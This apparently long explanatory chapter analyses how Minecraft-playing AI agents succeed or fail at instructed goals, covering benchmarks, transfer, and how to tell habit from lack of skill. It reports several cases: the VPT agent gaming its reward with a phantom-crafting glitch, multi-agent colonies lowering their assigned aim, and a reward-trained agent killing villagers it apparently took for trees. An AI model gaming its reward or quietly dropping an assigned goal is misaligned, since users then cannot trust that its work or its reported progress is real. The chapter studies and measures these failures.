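Neither version of VPT receives an instruction, yet the early-game version has the highest score for navigation and beats STEVE-1 in combat. The navigation tasks include exploring and finding a forest, which VPT tends to do anyway. Having a goal helps most clearly in mining and building. GROOT, which receives a video of the task, scored 65% for building a snow golem. STEVE-1, which receives a text prompt, scored 5%, and the early-game VPT scored zero.

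Three of the agents did worse on average on the composite tasks than on the atomic tasks. The exception was the VPT agent trained to get diamonds, whose composite average came entirely from one familiar task. It scored 90% for making a crafting table from scratch, which is an early step towards getting diamonds, but zero on the two unfamiliar tasks of dyeing and shearing a sheep and of tilling soil and planting seeds.

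These results do not show whether agents have trouble combining skills, because Zheng and colleagues did not include the parts of each combination among the 30 atomic tasks. The expected success rate for two steps is

P(both) = P(first) · P(second, once the first is done)

An agent that dyes a sheep in 60% of attempts, and then shears it in 50% of those, would complete both steps in 30% of attempts. To show that combining steps is itself a problem for the agent, researchers would have to measure how often it completes the second step when the first is already done for it, then show that it completes both less often than the product of the two success rates.

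The effect of a longer chain is easier to examine, since two goals appear both with the materials supplied and from scratch. STEVE-1 scored the same in both versions, 45% for a crafting table and 35% for diamonds, as did the early-game VPT, with 30% for each goal. GROOT's diamond score was only somewhat lower from scratch, at 71% compared with 81%. The diamond-trained VPT even scored higher from scratch (50%) than with the ore nearby (15%). But these are progress scores, which give credit for early steps, so an agent can earn points for a diamond by chopping wood. Rates of full success fall much more steeply. Dreamer 4, for example, nearly always got a log but hardly ever a diamond.

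Zheng and colleagues also made six tasks harder without changing the goal. In the simple version of "sleep in bed", the bed stands in front of the agent on an empty plain. In the hard version, the agent and the bed are inside a house. GROOT's progress on this task fell from 85% to 50%, and in some attempts it used a chest or walked out of the house. Its average over the six tasks fell from 50% to 36%, though its score for mining iron ore rose slightly. GROOT made only ten attempts at each version, so its scores for single tasks are rough. The drop shows that a skill can be fragile even when the goal and the action are familiar.

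### Goals with no simple check

The BASALT contests, which began in 2021, set agents tasks that are hard to score with a program, such as making a waterfall or building a house, so people judged the results. A later dataset based on the contests also breaks the tasks into subgoals and includes judgements of how human the agent's behaviour looks. Zheng and colleagues argue that human ratings limit how many attempts researchers can evaluate, so they use GPT-4o instead.

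MCU includes a waterfall task too. The two VPT agents, which were given no instruction, scored 20% and 25% for progress. GROOT and STEVE-1, which were instructed, scored 15% and 5%, so the scores provide no evidence that either was pursuing the goal. One advantage of these scores over the results on MineDojo's creative tasks is that GPT-4o, which judged the agents, had no part in training them.

In *MineCEraft*, Lee, Sidhu and colleagues (2026) wrote rules that any acceptable building should satisfy, instead of using a judge. With an expert in construction engineering, they wrote 723 tasks of 17 types, including arch bridges, domes and wheelchair-accessible houses. Many different structures can meet each request. Programs check the material, shape and size, whether every block connects to the ground, and whether the agent built the supports before the roof. Most blocks can float in Minecraft,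 but the agents are instructed to build as if in the real world.

The agents wrote code for Mineflayer and could not see what they built. GPT-5 mini satisfied every pass-or-fail check in 39.6% of problems, Gemini 3 Pro in 38.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 26.6% and Llama 4 in 0.4%. Two people with graduate degrees in construction engineering solved about 90% of a subset of 25 tasks. All four models date from 2025, so the gap between models and people may be smaller for newer models.

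Most of the errors look like missing spatial skill. Among the problems that checked each property, GPT-5 mini got the material right in 90.1%, the size in 77.0%, and the shape in only 37.8%. An agent that gets the material and size right has evidently understood much of the request. Wording also mattered for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose materials and shapes more accurately when told to "construct" something than when told to "build" or "create" it.

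Lee and colleagues grade stability separately, by simulating the stress in the finished structure:

stability score = min(1, σ_ref / σ_max)

Here σ_max is the highest stress in the agent's structure and σ_ref is the highest stress in a good design made by a person. For a flat roof on five columns, evenly spread columns gave a peak stress of about 60 megapascals. A design from Claude 3.7 Sonnet put two of the columns side by side and reached about 140 megapascals, for a score of 0.43.

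Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a structure can pass all their checks and still be a poor one. Another of their examples, which asked for the largest one-room cabin that could be built from 56 planks, suggests how this could happen. The best answer by their measure is a hollow cube four blocks wide, since 4³ − 2³ = 56. The models often found it, while the human participants never did, even after several attempts. But the cube uses all 56 planks for its walls, floor and roof and has no opening for a door, so a person who wanted a cabin would probably not want this one.

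### Minecraft as an unfamiliar game

The agents in the studies so far either trained on Minecraft play or used a code library made for the game. The agent in *SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, did neither. It is a small Gemini model, Flash-Lite, that the researchers fine-tuned on recordings of people playing in other 3D games and research environments, then trained further by reinforcement learning in the same environments. It sees the screen and writes text that a program converts into key presses and mouse movements.

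The researchers tested SIMA 2 on 50 of MineDojo's programmatic tasks in combat, harvesting and the technology tree, with 15 starting situations for each. It succeeded at 26 of the 50 kinds of task, including harvesting coal and fighting skeletons. SIMA 1, an earlier agent without a Gemini model, succeeded at only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. The 26 is the number of kinds of task SIMA 2 could complete, so it does not mean that the agent succeeded in 52% of attempts.

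People who had played other video games but never Minecraft succeeded in roughly 19% of their first attempts at 16 of these tasks. The SIMA Team warns against drawing strong conclusions from comparing them with the agents. The people tended to run out of time, while the agents tended to explore badly.

Minecraft's look, menus and mechanics were new to SIMA 2, but the goals were fairly ordinary, since gathering wood and fighting monsters are common in the games it trained on. Gemini's training data also included text about Minecraft, so the researchers tested the agent in ASKA, a game released to the public in June 2024 that probably appeared less in that data. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points there too, and could find a campfire that looked different from those in its training. But ASKA is a survival game about Vikings, like Valheim, one of the training games.

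SIMA 2 also improved at a fixed set of ASKA tasks by practising without human demonstrations. A separate Gemini model scored each attempt from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on its own scored attempts until its results passed 50, the threshold for success, across the whole set. The same kind of score both guided the training and measured the improvement, a weakness MineCLIP also had on the creative tasks. However, the researchers had adjusted the scoring instructions to agree with human preferences.

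Cai and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction, from Minecraft to other games. They trained ROCKET-2 only on Minecraft, then connected its outputs by hand to the controls of Doom, DMLab and environments built with the Unreal Engine. In an Unreal rescue challenge, its left click picked up an injured person and its right click put the person on a stretcher. It succeeded in 38% of attempts, compared with 26% for the organisers' system, and ranked first of 57 entries.

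The agent's goal was a picture with the injured person marked, and later a picture with the stretcher marked, so it did not need to know what a stretcher was, and the order of the steps came from outside the policy. The result is good evidence that finding and approaching a marked object can carry over to another game. Cai and colleagues attribute this partly to a vision network trained on general images, which they left unchanged. In a harder test within Minecraft, they gave ROCKET-2 a picture of someone building a bridge in a different world. The agent stacked blocks under itself and then began to build sideways, but did not manage a proper bridge.

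### The same goal under different rules

An agent that knows the usual recipe for a pickaxe can follow it without working anything out. Changing the recipe means the usual steps no longer make a pickaxe, much as moving the coin in CoinRun meant the usual route no longer reliably led to it.

Yu and Lu (2024) tested their agent, ADAM, in a version of Minecraft whose technology tree they had changed by removing some links between items and adding others, so that the usual guides were wrong. In the ordinary game, the best earlier agent could also get a diamond, but ADAM was 2.2 times as fast. In the changed game, only ADAM got one. The other agents, including Voyager, got no further than raw iron before they ran out of steps, and ADAM reached raw iron 4.6 times as fast as the best of them.

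ADAM learns the rules by experiment. It sees each action as a letter instead of a name like "craftPlanks", so its language model cannot guess what the action does. Suppose ADAM is carrying logs and a crafting table, tries an action and gets planks. The model may list both items as requirements. ADAM then repeats the action several times without the logs and gets no planks, so it keeps logs on the list. When it repeats the action without the table, it still gets planks, so it drops the table from the list. After enough of these tests, it can plan from its own map of the technology tree.

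ADAM had one advantage in this comparison because, while learning, it could start fresh copies of the game with any items it had already discovered, which Voyager was not designed to do. Agents relying on remembered recipes got stuck when the recipes changed, but the experiment does not show whether they would have failed with the same chance to experiment. An agent that got stuck did not necessarily have the wrong goal, since it may have been trying to reach a diamond with false beliefs about how to do so.

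In *Mars*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2024) made broader changes to Crafter, the two-dimensional imitation of Minecraft. In their altered worlds, mining stone may yield diamonds, a table may cost two diamonds, cows may attack, and lava may be harmless. A program checks that every achievement is still possible. They tested two reinforcement learning agents, PPO and Dreamer 3, and several agents that used GPT-4, including one based on Voyager and JARVIS-1.

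All of these agents did worse in the altered worlds than in ordinary Crafter, by an amount that depended on the kind and number of changes. For the GPT-4 agents, this looks like the result of depending on what they had read. But the reinforcement learning agents had read nothing, and the researchers trained them afresh in each world for a million steps. They did worse too, so the altered worlds must be partly harder in themselves. A better estimate of how much GPT-4 depended on recall would be

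effect of recall ≈ GPT-4 agent's drop − retrained agent's drop

with both drops as a share of the agent's score in ordinary Crafter. This is still rough, because the two kinds of agent may find different things hard.

Tang and colleagues got better results from an agent that stops after each subgoal to write down any rule it may have discovered, such as "mining stone yields diamonds", and consults these rules later. *WALL-E 2.0* (2025) uses a related method in the same worlds, checking the agent's next action against a model of the rules.

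### Is success only recall?

A language model may succeed in Minecraft only because it has read about the game. Tang and colleagues object that language-model agents can pass most tests with stored knowledge. Zhu and colleagues' results for GITM support this objection, since adding wiki text and recipes made the agent much more successful. Stored knowledge may also explain the Gemini team's dragon kill.

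The usual reply is that knowing a fact is different from acting on it. The best evidence for this comes from the SIMA Team. Before any training on gameplay, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in only 3.2% of tasks across the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%. Both models could presumably have explained how to chop down a tree. The unfamiliar action format may have caused some of the failures, although the researchers had put considerable effort into prompts that explained it. After training on other games, the agent could use Gemini's knowledge of Minecraft to harvest and fight there.

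The reply succeeds as a defence of the agents' skill, because a recalled guide does not specify which way to turn when a skeleton is behind the agent, or how far to move the mouse to reach a menu slot. It is less convincing for agents that act through Mineflayer, because the library handles most of these movements.

Neither the objection nor the reply settles what goal an agent is pursuing. Comparing the same model before and after gameplay training shows whether it can act on what it knows. Changing the recipes shows whether it can do without a remembered route, but only if the agent has time to learn the new route and a retrained agent is used to measure how hard the new rules are. An agent could pass both tests and still pursue only the goals that players usually have. Researchers can detect this only by keeping the rules the same and asking for something players seldom do, in a place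 where the usual action is also available. Baker and colleagues ran a small test of this kind when they asked their agent for a wooden pickaxe although it could make a stone one.

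## When agents do something easier or more familiar than what was asked

Baker and colleagues asked their agent for a wooden pickaxe, and it made a stone one, probably out of habit. Habit is one of at least five reasons an agent can do something other than what the user requested. For each reason, the table gives a sign that would distinguish it from a capability failure.

| Route | Example | Sign that skill is not the problem |
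|---|---|---|
| Habit outweighs the instruction | Told to get dirt, the agent chops a tree, as players usually do | It gets dirt when the instruction has more influence on its actions |
| The scene suggests another task | Told to chop a tree in a landscape where it has only ever hunted sheep, it hunts a sheep | It chops trees on request in other landscapes |
| The planner lowers its aim | Told to build a town, the planner settles for a shelter | The controller can carry out the steps that the planner dropped |
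| The agent stops at something that looks finished | Told to make a pickaxe, it lays out the materials and stops | It finishes the job if it has to continue |
| The reward favours another outcome | It collects the reward for an item without making the item | Its reward rises in training while a separate count of the real outcome does not |

The routes can overlap because every habit is a response to some scene. Here, "habit" means a response that appears across many scenes, while the scene route covers responses tied to a particular one.

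### Why the scene rarely reveals the task

A policy that learns by imitation will use its instruction only if the instruction helps it predict the next action. In *Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction* (2023), Cai, Wang and colleagues showed how much this depends on the scene. They trained policies to collect logs and hunt sheep. In one version, both tasks took place on grassy plains with trees and animals. In the other, the sheep hunts took place on snowy plains. The terrain is similar, so the tasks should be about equally hard, but the snow reveals which task the agent has to do. The policies did considerably better in the version with snow.

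Most Minecraft scenes don't show which task the player is doing. Cai and colleagues plotted frames from successful attempts at several tasks in Minecraft and in Meta-World, a set of tasks for a robot arm, placing similar frames close together. The Meta-World frames mostly formed separate groups by task, while the Minecraft frames were mixed together. A robot arm in front of a window is probably there to open it, but a player in a field may want the tree, the sheep or the poppies.

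If the scene reveals the task, a policy can ignore the instruction and perform just as well. A policy trained on the snowy version could have learned "hunt sheep when there is snow", and it would pass any test arranged the same way. Asking it for logs in the snow would expose this, as moving the coin exposed a similar problem in CoinRun.

If the scene does not reveal the task, the policy needs the goal, but using it may still improve the training score very little. The most that the goal can reduce the behaviour-cloning loss is

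gain = average over steps of log [p(a | o, g) / p(a | o)]

where p(a | o, g) is the best possible prediction of the player's action a from the observations o and the goal g, and p(a | o) is the best possible prediction without the goal.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a player takes 200 steps to find, approach and chop a tree, and the goal helps to predict only the 10 steps in which the player turns towards the tree instead of a sheep. If the goal raises the probability of the right action at those steps from 50% to 90%, the log-probability rises by 0.59 at each of them but by only 0.03 on average over all 200. At the other steps, the policy can predict well by continuing whatever the player is already doing. Cai and colleagues' policy also received its own previous action as an input, which probably made this even easier. During play, however, the policy has to make the turn itself,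 and if it has learned mainly to continue, it will start on whatever is most common.

### Measuring whether the goal makes a difference

Cai and colleagues got their training data by running VPT without instructions and keeping the episodes in which it happened to complete one of their tasks. The four tasks on the plains were chopping an oak and hunting a sheep, a cow or a pig. The team measured success (how often the agent completed the requested task) and precision (the requested task's share of all the tasks it completed).

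Precision is useful here because we know what it would be, on average, for an agent that ignores its instructions. Such an agent completes the same mixture of tasks whatever the instruction is. The four tasks' shares of that mixture add up to 100%, so its average precision over the four instructions is about 25%, regardless of how skilled it is or how strongly it prefers trees.

| Policy on the plains | Success (%) | Precision (%) |
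|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning, with the goal as input | 25 | 23 |
| With an estimate of the steps remaining | 31 | 22 |
| With a goal-sensitive network | 32 | 43 |
| With both | 55 | 70 |
| With both, but no goal as input | 25 | 26 |

The plain policy received the goal but had the same precision as an agent that ignores it. Its low success rate was probably not due only to a lack of skill, because the same kind of network succeeded in 45% to 48% of attempts at chopping trees, hunting cows and hunting sheep when Cai and colleagues trained it on one task at a time.

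They made two changes. The goal-sensitive network lets the goal control how the policy processes the picture. In each of six blocks, the goal produces a weight between 0 and 1 for every visual feature:

output = σ(goal features) × image features + block's input

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A feature that responds to wool can have a high weight when the goal is a sheep and a low weight when the goal is a tree. The plain policy joins the goal to the visual features only after the network has processed the picture.

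The other change gives the policy an estimate of how many steps remain in the task. Cai and colleagues subtract a small constant from this estimate during play, which favours actions that finish the task sooner. On its own, the estimate raised success by six points but left precision at 22%. The agent completed more tasks without following its instructions any better, so success alone would have been a misleading measure of instruction following.

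The last row of the table shows what the agent did without a goal. It still chopped a tree in 44% of attempts, and it killed a sheep in about 24%, a cow in about 24% and a pig in only 11%. Cai and colleagues attribute the higher rate for trees to trees being more common than animals. An instructed agent therefore has to chop trees in well over 44% of attempts before its success is good evidence that it followed the instruction.

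Even the best policy often did something other than what it was told to do. In a forest with 13 tasks, plain cloning reached a precision of 13% and the full method 29%, while an agent that ignored its instructions would have reached about 8%.

An agent can also have high precision because it has learned fewer competing habits. When Cai and colleagues moved the agent trained on the plains to a flat world with unfamiliar animals such as wolves, its precision in hunting sheep, cows and pigs was 83%. An agent trained in the flat world had a precision of only 49%, although it succeeded slightly more often. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that the plains agent copes well with distractions, but it may have been more precise because it had never learned to hunt wolves.

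### The tree, the diamond and the dropped logs

The reward-trained VPT agent takes no instructions, so the closest thing to a request is its reward for working towards a diamond pickaxe. When Jucys and colleagues gave it an iron pickaxe and a choice between a tree and diamond ore, it chose the tree once and the ore once.

Two trials are too few to show which target the agent prefers, since the 95% confidence interval for its probability of choosing the tree runs from about 1% to 99%. More trials would give a better estimate, but choosing the tree would still not be clear evidence of a wrong goal, because an agent that starts with only an iron pickaxe needs wood to make a diamond one. The recipe takes two sticks as well as three diamonds and requires a crafting table. The agent could also chop the tree first and then return for the ore. A better test would supply the sticks and the table,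 then record whether the agent ever mined the ore.

In one run, the agent dropped the logs it already had and went to look for trees. This seems more like habit. Jucys and colleagues suggest that it put the agent back in a familiar situation, since its episodes normally begin with chopping. Unlike the agent's attacks on villagers, this behaviour is hard to explain as mistaking one object for another.

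But the agent normally crafted with the logs, so it clearly had the skill, and a habit that takes over in about one in 500 episodes is weak. The agent may also have dropped the logs by accident. It samples each action from its predicted probabilities, so it occasionally takes a very unlikely one, and closing the Minecraft inventory while holding an item on the cursor drops that item on the ground. An agent with no logs would then reasonably look for a tree.

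### When the planner lowers its aim

An agent that plans with a language model can understand a request correctly and still do something more modest. This may have happened in a 2026 trial by the start-up Olam Labs and Y Combinator Labs, part of the start-up investor Y Combinator. They put 50 agents into one Minecraft world for three hours and told them to build a thriving civilization. The agents all used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and could write programs, exchange messages and share files.

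According to Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen*, the agents felled almost every tree within reach in the first 90 seconds. Nobody had appointed a leader, but 46 of the other 49 agents sent their first message to Ada, whose name was at the top of the directory, and she ended up in charge. After nightfall, monsters killed 22 agents before the 20th minute, and there were 34 deaths in the whole trial.

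After the first night, "many ambitious initial tasks were abandoned," according to the researchers quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*. Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado* reports that after the third night, Ada told the agents to stop digging and exploring far away, and to wait for safe tasks in lit, closed shelters. The colony ran short of food and put much of its effort into administration. Four agents spent 11 minutes choosing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal and one wheat plant.

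This fits the description of a lowered aim. The order to wait was written down, so an observer can see where the plan changed. The agents could also dig and explore, since Ada had to tell them to stop. Death was a minor setback, because a player who died lost its equipment but returned immediately.

The four Gemini agents that killed the Ender Dragon kept working towards it despite dying about 5.6 times per player per hour of play, compared with 0.2 in the civilization trial. But they used a different model from the civilization agents and were instructed to pursue the objective. Their goal also had a definite end, unlike "Build a thriving civilization", which can reasonably include keeping everyone alive. Ada's order may have been a poor way of pursuing the goal she was given, rather than a replacement for it.

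The trial is also weaker evidence than its 50 agents might suggest. It was a single run with a single model, as Berliner Zeitung points out. The agents followed one leader, so her decision counts as roughly one observation. Rerunning the trial with the monsters switched off would show whether the deaths caused the retreat. A run with a more definite request, such as a walled village with 50 beds, would show whether the vagueness of the original request caused it. Voyager's preference for feasible tasks differs from the retreat because nobody had asked Voyager for anything harder.

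An agent may also lower its aim because it wrongly believes something is impossible. In another game from the same project, ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents played against ten agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and a bug in their tools stopped them from breaking blocks. Tom's Hardware reports that the GPT agents diagnosed the bug and shared ways round it, while several Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. The workarounds show the task was still possible, but finding one takes skill, so this case is partly a capability failure.

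Beebom's *GPT-6 Astra Spent Hours Farming Potatoes in Minecraft* (2026) describes something similar in a 141-hour run by the evaluation company Vals AI. The agent had collected six blaze rods and three ender pearls, which players need to reach the dragon. A creeper, a monster that explodes, then destroyed the chest holding these items, and the agent farmed potatoes for the next several hours. It may have given up on its earlier aim or been building up food for another attempt. Its written plans from those hours might show which.

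### Stopping at something that looks finished

HiSTEVE, the agent with a planner and a low-level policy, has to decide when each subtask is complete. If it stops a subtask too early, the next one starts without what it needs, but continuing for too long wastes time and may undo the agent's work.

Tang and colleagues tested several models only on judging whether a task was complete. They took 4,674 moments from recordings of people mining, killing, crafting and smelting, half from before the task was complete and half from after. Each model received the instruction, the current frame and four frames from the previous 0.8 seconds. The table gives the two kinds of error in percent.

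| Model | Unfinished tasks judged complete | Finished tasks judged incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters | 3.0 | 97.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 35 billion parameters | 3.7 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 27.7 | 32.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.1 | 23.9 |
| Tang and colleagues' detector | 14.0 | 13.5 |

The Qwen models almost always answered "incomplete", so their low error rate in the first column means little. Tang and colleagues' detector did best despite having only 1.4 billion parameters, but it was the only one trained on this task. It also receives internal signals from the policy that is playing.

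False alarms would be a bigger problem in actual play than they appear in the table, because most checks happen before a task is complete. Suppose, for illustration, that one check in ten comes after completion. In 1,000 checks, GPT-5.5 would then correctly report completion 76 times and wrongly report it 181 times, so about 70% of its reports would be wrong, compared with 59% for the detector. HiSTEVE therefore waits for two positive results in a row and then checks the screen again before recording a success.

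These results show that the judgement is difficult, but not how often agents stop early, because the moments came from human play and no agent acted on the answers. A short clip may also not contain the answer, for example when the player picked up the log two seconds earlier. Researchers could test whether an early stop caused a particular failure by blocking the stop signal and letting the policy continue with the same instruction. If it then finishes, it already had the skill. Early stopping might explain some of HiSTEVE's failures in menus, where the policy laid out a recipe and never took the finished item, although clumsy use of the cursor could also be the cause.

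### Phantom crafting

The clearest case of a reward favouring another outcome comes from VPT's reinforcement learning. *AI Finds A Way* describes the crafting glitch involved. A player can click on an item in Minecraft's recipe book to fill the crafting grid with the right materials. If the player closes the inventory before the grid has filled, the item can appear in the inventory without being crafted. The player keeps the materials but cannot use the item.

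The reward function checked the inventory, so it rewarded the agent for these phantom items. The agent learned to trigger the glitch for a crafting table, and then had no real table for making a wooden pickaxe.

This is specification gaming rather than goal misgeneralization, because the agent was rewarded for crafting that had not happened. The game recorded no crafting event, so comparing its records with the rewards would have exposed the problem. A simple capability failure would have produced neither crafting events nor reward.

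A phantom table brings a quick point but blocks the tools that lead to much larger rewards, so the agent ends up with a lower total than it would get by crafting properly. This differs from the usual picture of reward gaming, in which the agent scores highly.

Agents that started from the version of VPT fine-tuned on early-game videos did not fall into using the glitch. The researchers think this is because those videos contain many examples of people crafting tables correctly, so the agents were more likely to do the same from the start. Once the agents often reached the later rewards, the glitch was no longer worth using.

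The researchers also suspect that phantom crafting is the main reason training from the original prior failed. *AI Finds A Way* describes that agent as unable to learn even the steps before a pickaxe. This is hard to reconcile with Baker and colleagues' finding that the agent learned to mine iron ore, which requires a stone pickaxe. The glitch may have held the agent back at a later stage, or only in some runs. Fixing the reward and training again from the same prior would test the explanation directly.

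### Swapping the instruction

The most direct way to find out whether an agent follows its instruction is to change the instruction and keep the world the same. For example, researchers could place a tree and a sheep at the same distance from the agent in 100 different worlds. They could then run each world with the instruction "chop a tree", with "kill a sheep" and with no instruction, and record which task the agent completes first.

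Two more conditions help to explain the results. In one, the agent is told to kill a sheep but starts in a scene that favors chopping wood, right in front of a tree with an axe in its hand. In the other, the researchers remove the trees to check that the agent can kill a sheep at all. The distance to the sheep and the time limit should stay the same, so that the check is no easier than the task.

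The table shows invented results for two imaginary agents. Each number is a percentage of 100 attempts. In the remaining attempts, the agent completed neither task.

| Condition | Agent A: log first | Agent A: sheep first | Agent B: log first | Agent B: sheep first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Chop a tree" | 90 | 4 | 90 | 3 |
| No instruction | 88 | 5 | 60 | 20 |
| "Kill a sheep" | 86 | 7 | 8 | 78 |
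| "Kill a sheep", facing a tree with an axe | 95 | 1 | 30 | 58 |
| "Kill a sheep", trees removed | 0 | 80 | 0 | 82 |

Both agents succeed in 90% of attempts at chopping a tree, so a benchmark with only that task could not tell them apart. A simple measure of the instruction's effect is

effect = P(log first | "chop a tree") − P(log first | "kill a sheep")

The effect is 90 − 86 = 4 percentage points for agent A and 82 points for agent B. With 100 attempts per instruction, the 95% confidence interval for agent A runs from about −5 to 13 points, so the true effect could be zero. Agent A would still score well on a benchmark made up mostly of familiar requests. If 19 of every 20 requests were for logs and one was for a sheep, its success rate would be 86%.

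Agent A kills the sheep in only 7% of attempts when trees are present, but in 80% once the trees are gone, so it has the skill. This is true whether or not the instruction caused the kills in the treeless scene. The low score is probably due to habit, because agent A goes for the tree under every instruction. Agent B follows its instruction, but its success at killing the sheep still falls from 78% to 58% when it starts in front of a tree.

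If the agent has a planner, researchers also need to record the subtasks it chooses. An agent whose planner writes "chop a tree" when the user asks it to kill a sheep would get the same scores as agent A, even if its low-level policy follows every instruction. Giving "kill a sheep" directly to the policy would show whether the planner or the policy caused the failure.

STEVE-1 can run without a goal because its training sometimes left the goal out. A model that has always received an instruction may behave oddly when given an empty one, because that input is unfamiliar. Giving it several unrelated instructions would be a safer comparison than removing the instruction.

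The test also needs many attempts because agents choose their actions partly at random. Researchers need about 200 attempts per instruction to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%. Many Minecraft studies run far fewer per task.

STEVE-1's dirt experiment changed the prompt while keeping the worlds the same, so it is better evidence about instruction-following than the near-tie with VPT. However, it did not control what was near the agent at the start. MCU generates its set-up commands automatically, so it would be fairly easy to add scenes where the surroundings favor a different task from the one requested.

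## Villagers mistaken for trees, and how much depends on the training run

An agent can also go wrong because one object looks like another. Minecraft's villagers are peaceful, game-controlled characters who trade with players. Jucys and colleagues found that the reward-trained VPT agent, which starts nearly every episode by chopping a tree, would attack a villager standing under leaves and sometimes kill him. They called this goal misgeneralization, though that label is open to dispute. Later work on 140 similar agents suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on chance events in training.

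### A villager in place of a trunk

Vision models often recognise an object by features that tend to appear with it. A tree trunk in Minecraft is a brown column with green leaves above it, and some villagers wear brown clothes. Jucys and colleagues therefore looked for villagers standing under leaves in a village. The agent sometimes attacked them, but the villagers quickly ran away and the agent stopped attacking.

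The researchers then replaced the trunk of an oak with a villager, leaving leaves and some logs above his head. Four invisible barrier blocks around him kept him still and stopped the agent from coming any closer. The agent headed for this "villager-tree" most of the time, and in roughly 30% of episodes it punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches. Jucys and colleagues do not say how many episodes they ran, and they describe the scene as contrived.

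The agent did not always keep punching the villager. In one 15-second recording, it ran to him, punched him for a few seconds, then looked up and chopped the logs above his head.

In another scene, two villagers stood under leaves at equal distances from the agent, one to the left and one to the right. Over roughly 100 runs, the agent went to each about half the time. In several runs, it ignored both and ran to trees further away, and once it turned round and went the other way. Every run started from the same scene, but the agent's actions are partly random, so an early camera movement can determine which villager it reaches.

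### What the network responds to

Jucys and colleagues also made saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output. While the agent was chopping, the marked pixels were mainly on the tree. When the agent was farther away, they were more on the leaves than on the trunk, which may explain why a villager under leaves attracts it. When a real tree and a villager under leaves were both in view, the real tree affected the output slightly more.

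The researchers acknowledge that saliency maps can be misleading, although theirs passed two standard checks. They also looked at the fifth layer of the network's vision system and found no clear boundary between the villager and the tree. However, their image of that layer compressed many signals into three colours, which may have hidden a difference that later layers could use.

Changing the network's signals gives more direct evidence about what triggers an attack. Jucys and colleagues recorded the signals in an early layer for a picture of a tree and for a picture of an empty field. They multiplied the difference by three and added it to the agent's signals as it played:

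new signals = usual signals + 3 · (tree signals − field signals)

Adding the difference made the agent keep punching the air even with no trees around, and subtracting it stopped the agent from punching a tree right in front of it. Attacking therefore seems to depend on something that distinguishes a tree from a field. The added signal also left the agent unable to do things it could do before, so it must have disturbed more than the recognition of trees. A useful next step would be to compare how much of this signal a villager produces under leaves and in the open.

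### A fix that left the agent stuck

When a real tree is straight ahead, the agent's probability of attacking is often above 99.99%. Jucys and colleagues tried blocking any attack with a probability below 99%. In this preliminary test, the agent stopped hitting the air as it ran and left alone the villager it had mistaken for a tree. It looked at a tree for a moment, chopped it, made a wooden pickaxe, and broke and picked up its crafting table. It then got stuck trying to dig down through the grass.

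The reason is probably that the agent's probability of attacking the ground was below 99%. A high probability of attack does not necessarily mean that the network has confidently identified what is in view. At a probability of 99% per action, the chance of making the 60 or so consecutive attacks needed to break a log is 0.99^60, or 55%, while at 99.99% it is 99.4%. Training to collect logs therefore favours extremely high attack probabilities in front of trees, and other useful actions may never need probabilities that high.

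A lower threshold for digging would let the agent continue, but something would have to recognise whether the agent was facing the ground or a villager, which is the original problem. The threshold also cannot stop an attack if the agent is certain that a villager is a tree.

### Testing the label

The definition that Shah and colleagues use requires that an agent behave badly in a new setting, keep its skills, and have a goal that an observer can attribute to it.

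The villager case meets the condition about behaving badly, though less clearly than CoinRun does. The agent earned reward for logs and none for hitting villagers, so the reward was correct on this point, even though the agent could also earn it with phantom crafting tables. But there was no penalty for killing a villager, so by the standard of the reward, the agent's only mistake was wasting time. An agent that cared only about this reward would have no reason to attack a villager it had recognised, but it would also have no reason to spare one that was in its way.

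The agent almost certainly kept its skills. It could chop real trees, and in the 15-second recording it chopped the logs right above the villager.

The VPT agent's goal is much harder to identify. In CoinRun, "go right" described the agent's behaviour very well, because Langosco and colleagues saw it keep moving right in every trial, even past the end wall. "Kill villagers under leaves" is a poor description of the VPT agent's behaviour, because it killed the villager in only about 30% of episodes and sometimes left him to go after the logs.

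The villager example lacks a baseline, which another experiment by Shah and colleagues includes. In their Monster Gridworld, agents collect apples, along with shields that protect them from monsters. One group trained on episodes of only 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was a good habit. In longer episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields they no longer needed. Agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps collected shields at about the same rate as a random agent once the monsters were gone. This comparison supports saying that the first group was pursuing shields. For the villager, a baseline would be how often the agent attacks a motionless villager in the open, or some other brown object under leaves.

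### A wrong goal or a mistaken trunk

Jucys and colleagues write that the agent "mistakenly identifies" the villager as a tree trunk. If so, its goal may be the intended one, to get wood, and its perception may be at fault. Or it may have learned to hit brown columns under leaves, which were nearly always trees in training. The two readings lead to different predictions in some situations.

| Situation | Wrong goal: hit brown columns under leaves | Right goal, mistaken perception | What the researchers saw |
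|---|---|---|---|
| The villager walks out from under the leaves | The agent loses interest | The agent loses interest | The agent lost interest |
| The villager moves, but still has leaves above him | The agent follows | The agent may stop, because trunks do not move | Not tested |
| Punching yields no wood | The agent keeps punching | The agent gives up after about the time a log takes | It killed the villager in roughly 30% of episodes, but moved on to the logs in one recording |
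| The attack ends | The agent looks for another brown column | The agent checks for wood or looks for more | In one run, it opened its inventory, which was empty |
| The agent already has all the wood it needs | It attacks anyway | It walks past, as it would walk past a tree | Not tested |

The villagers' escape from the agent is no help in choosing between the readings, because both predict that the agent would lose interest.

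The lack of wood is more informative, because the agent's memory covers about twice the time it takes to break a log by hand and so should contain evidence that this "trunk" is not breaking normally. An agent that wanted wood and could use that evidence would rarely punch 20 times. But the agent may have kept attacking simply because it was already attacking, a habit that learning from recordings encourages.

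However, the agent opened its inventory after attacking the villager-tree, as it normally does after attacking a tree. This suggests that it treated the villager as a source of wood. It could also have been following a fixed sequence, opening its inventory after a burst of attacks whatever the target was.

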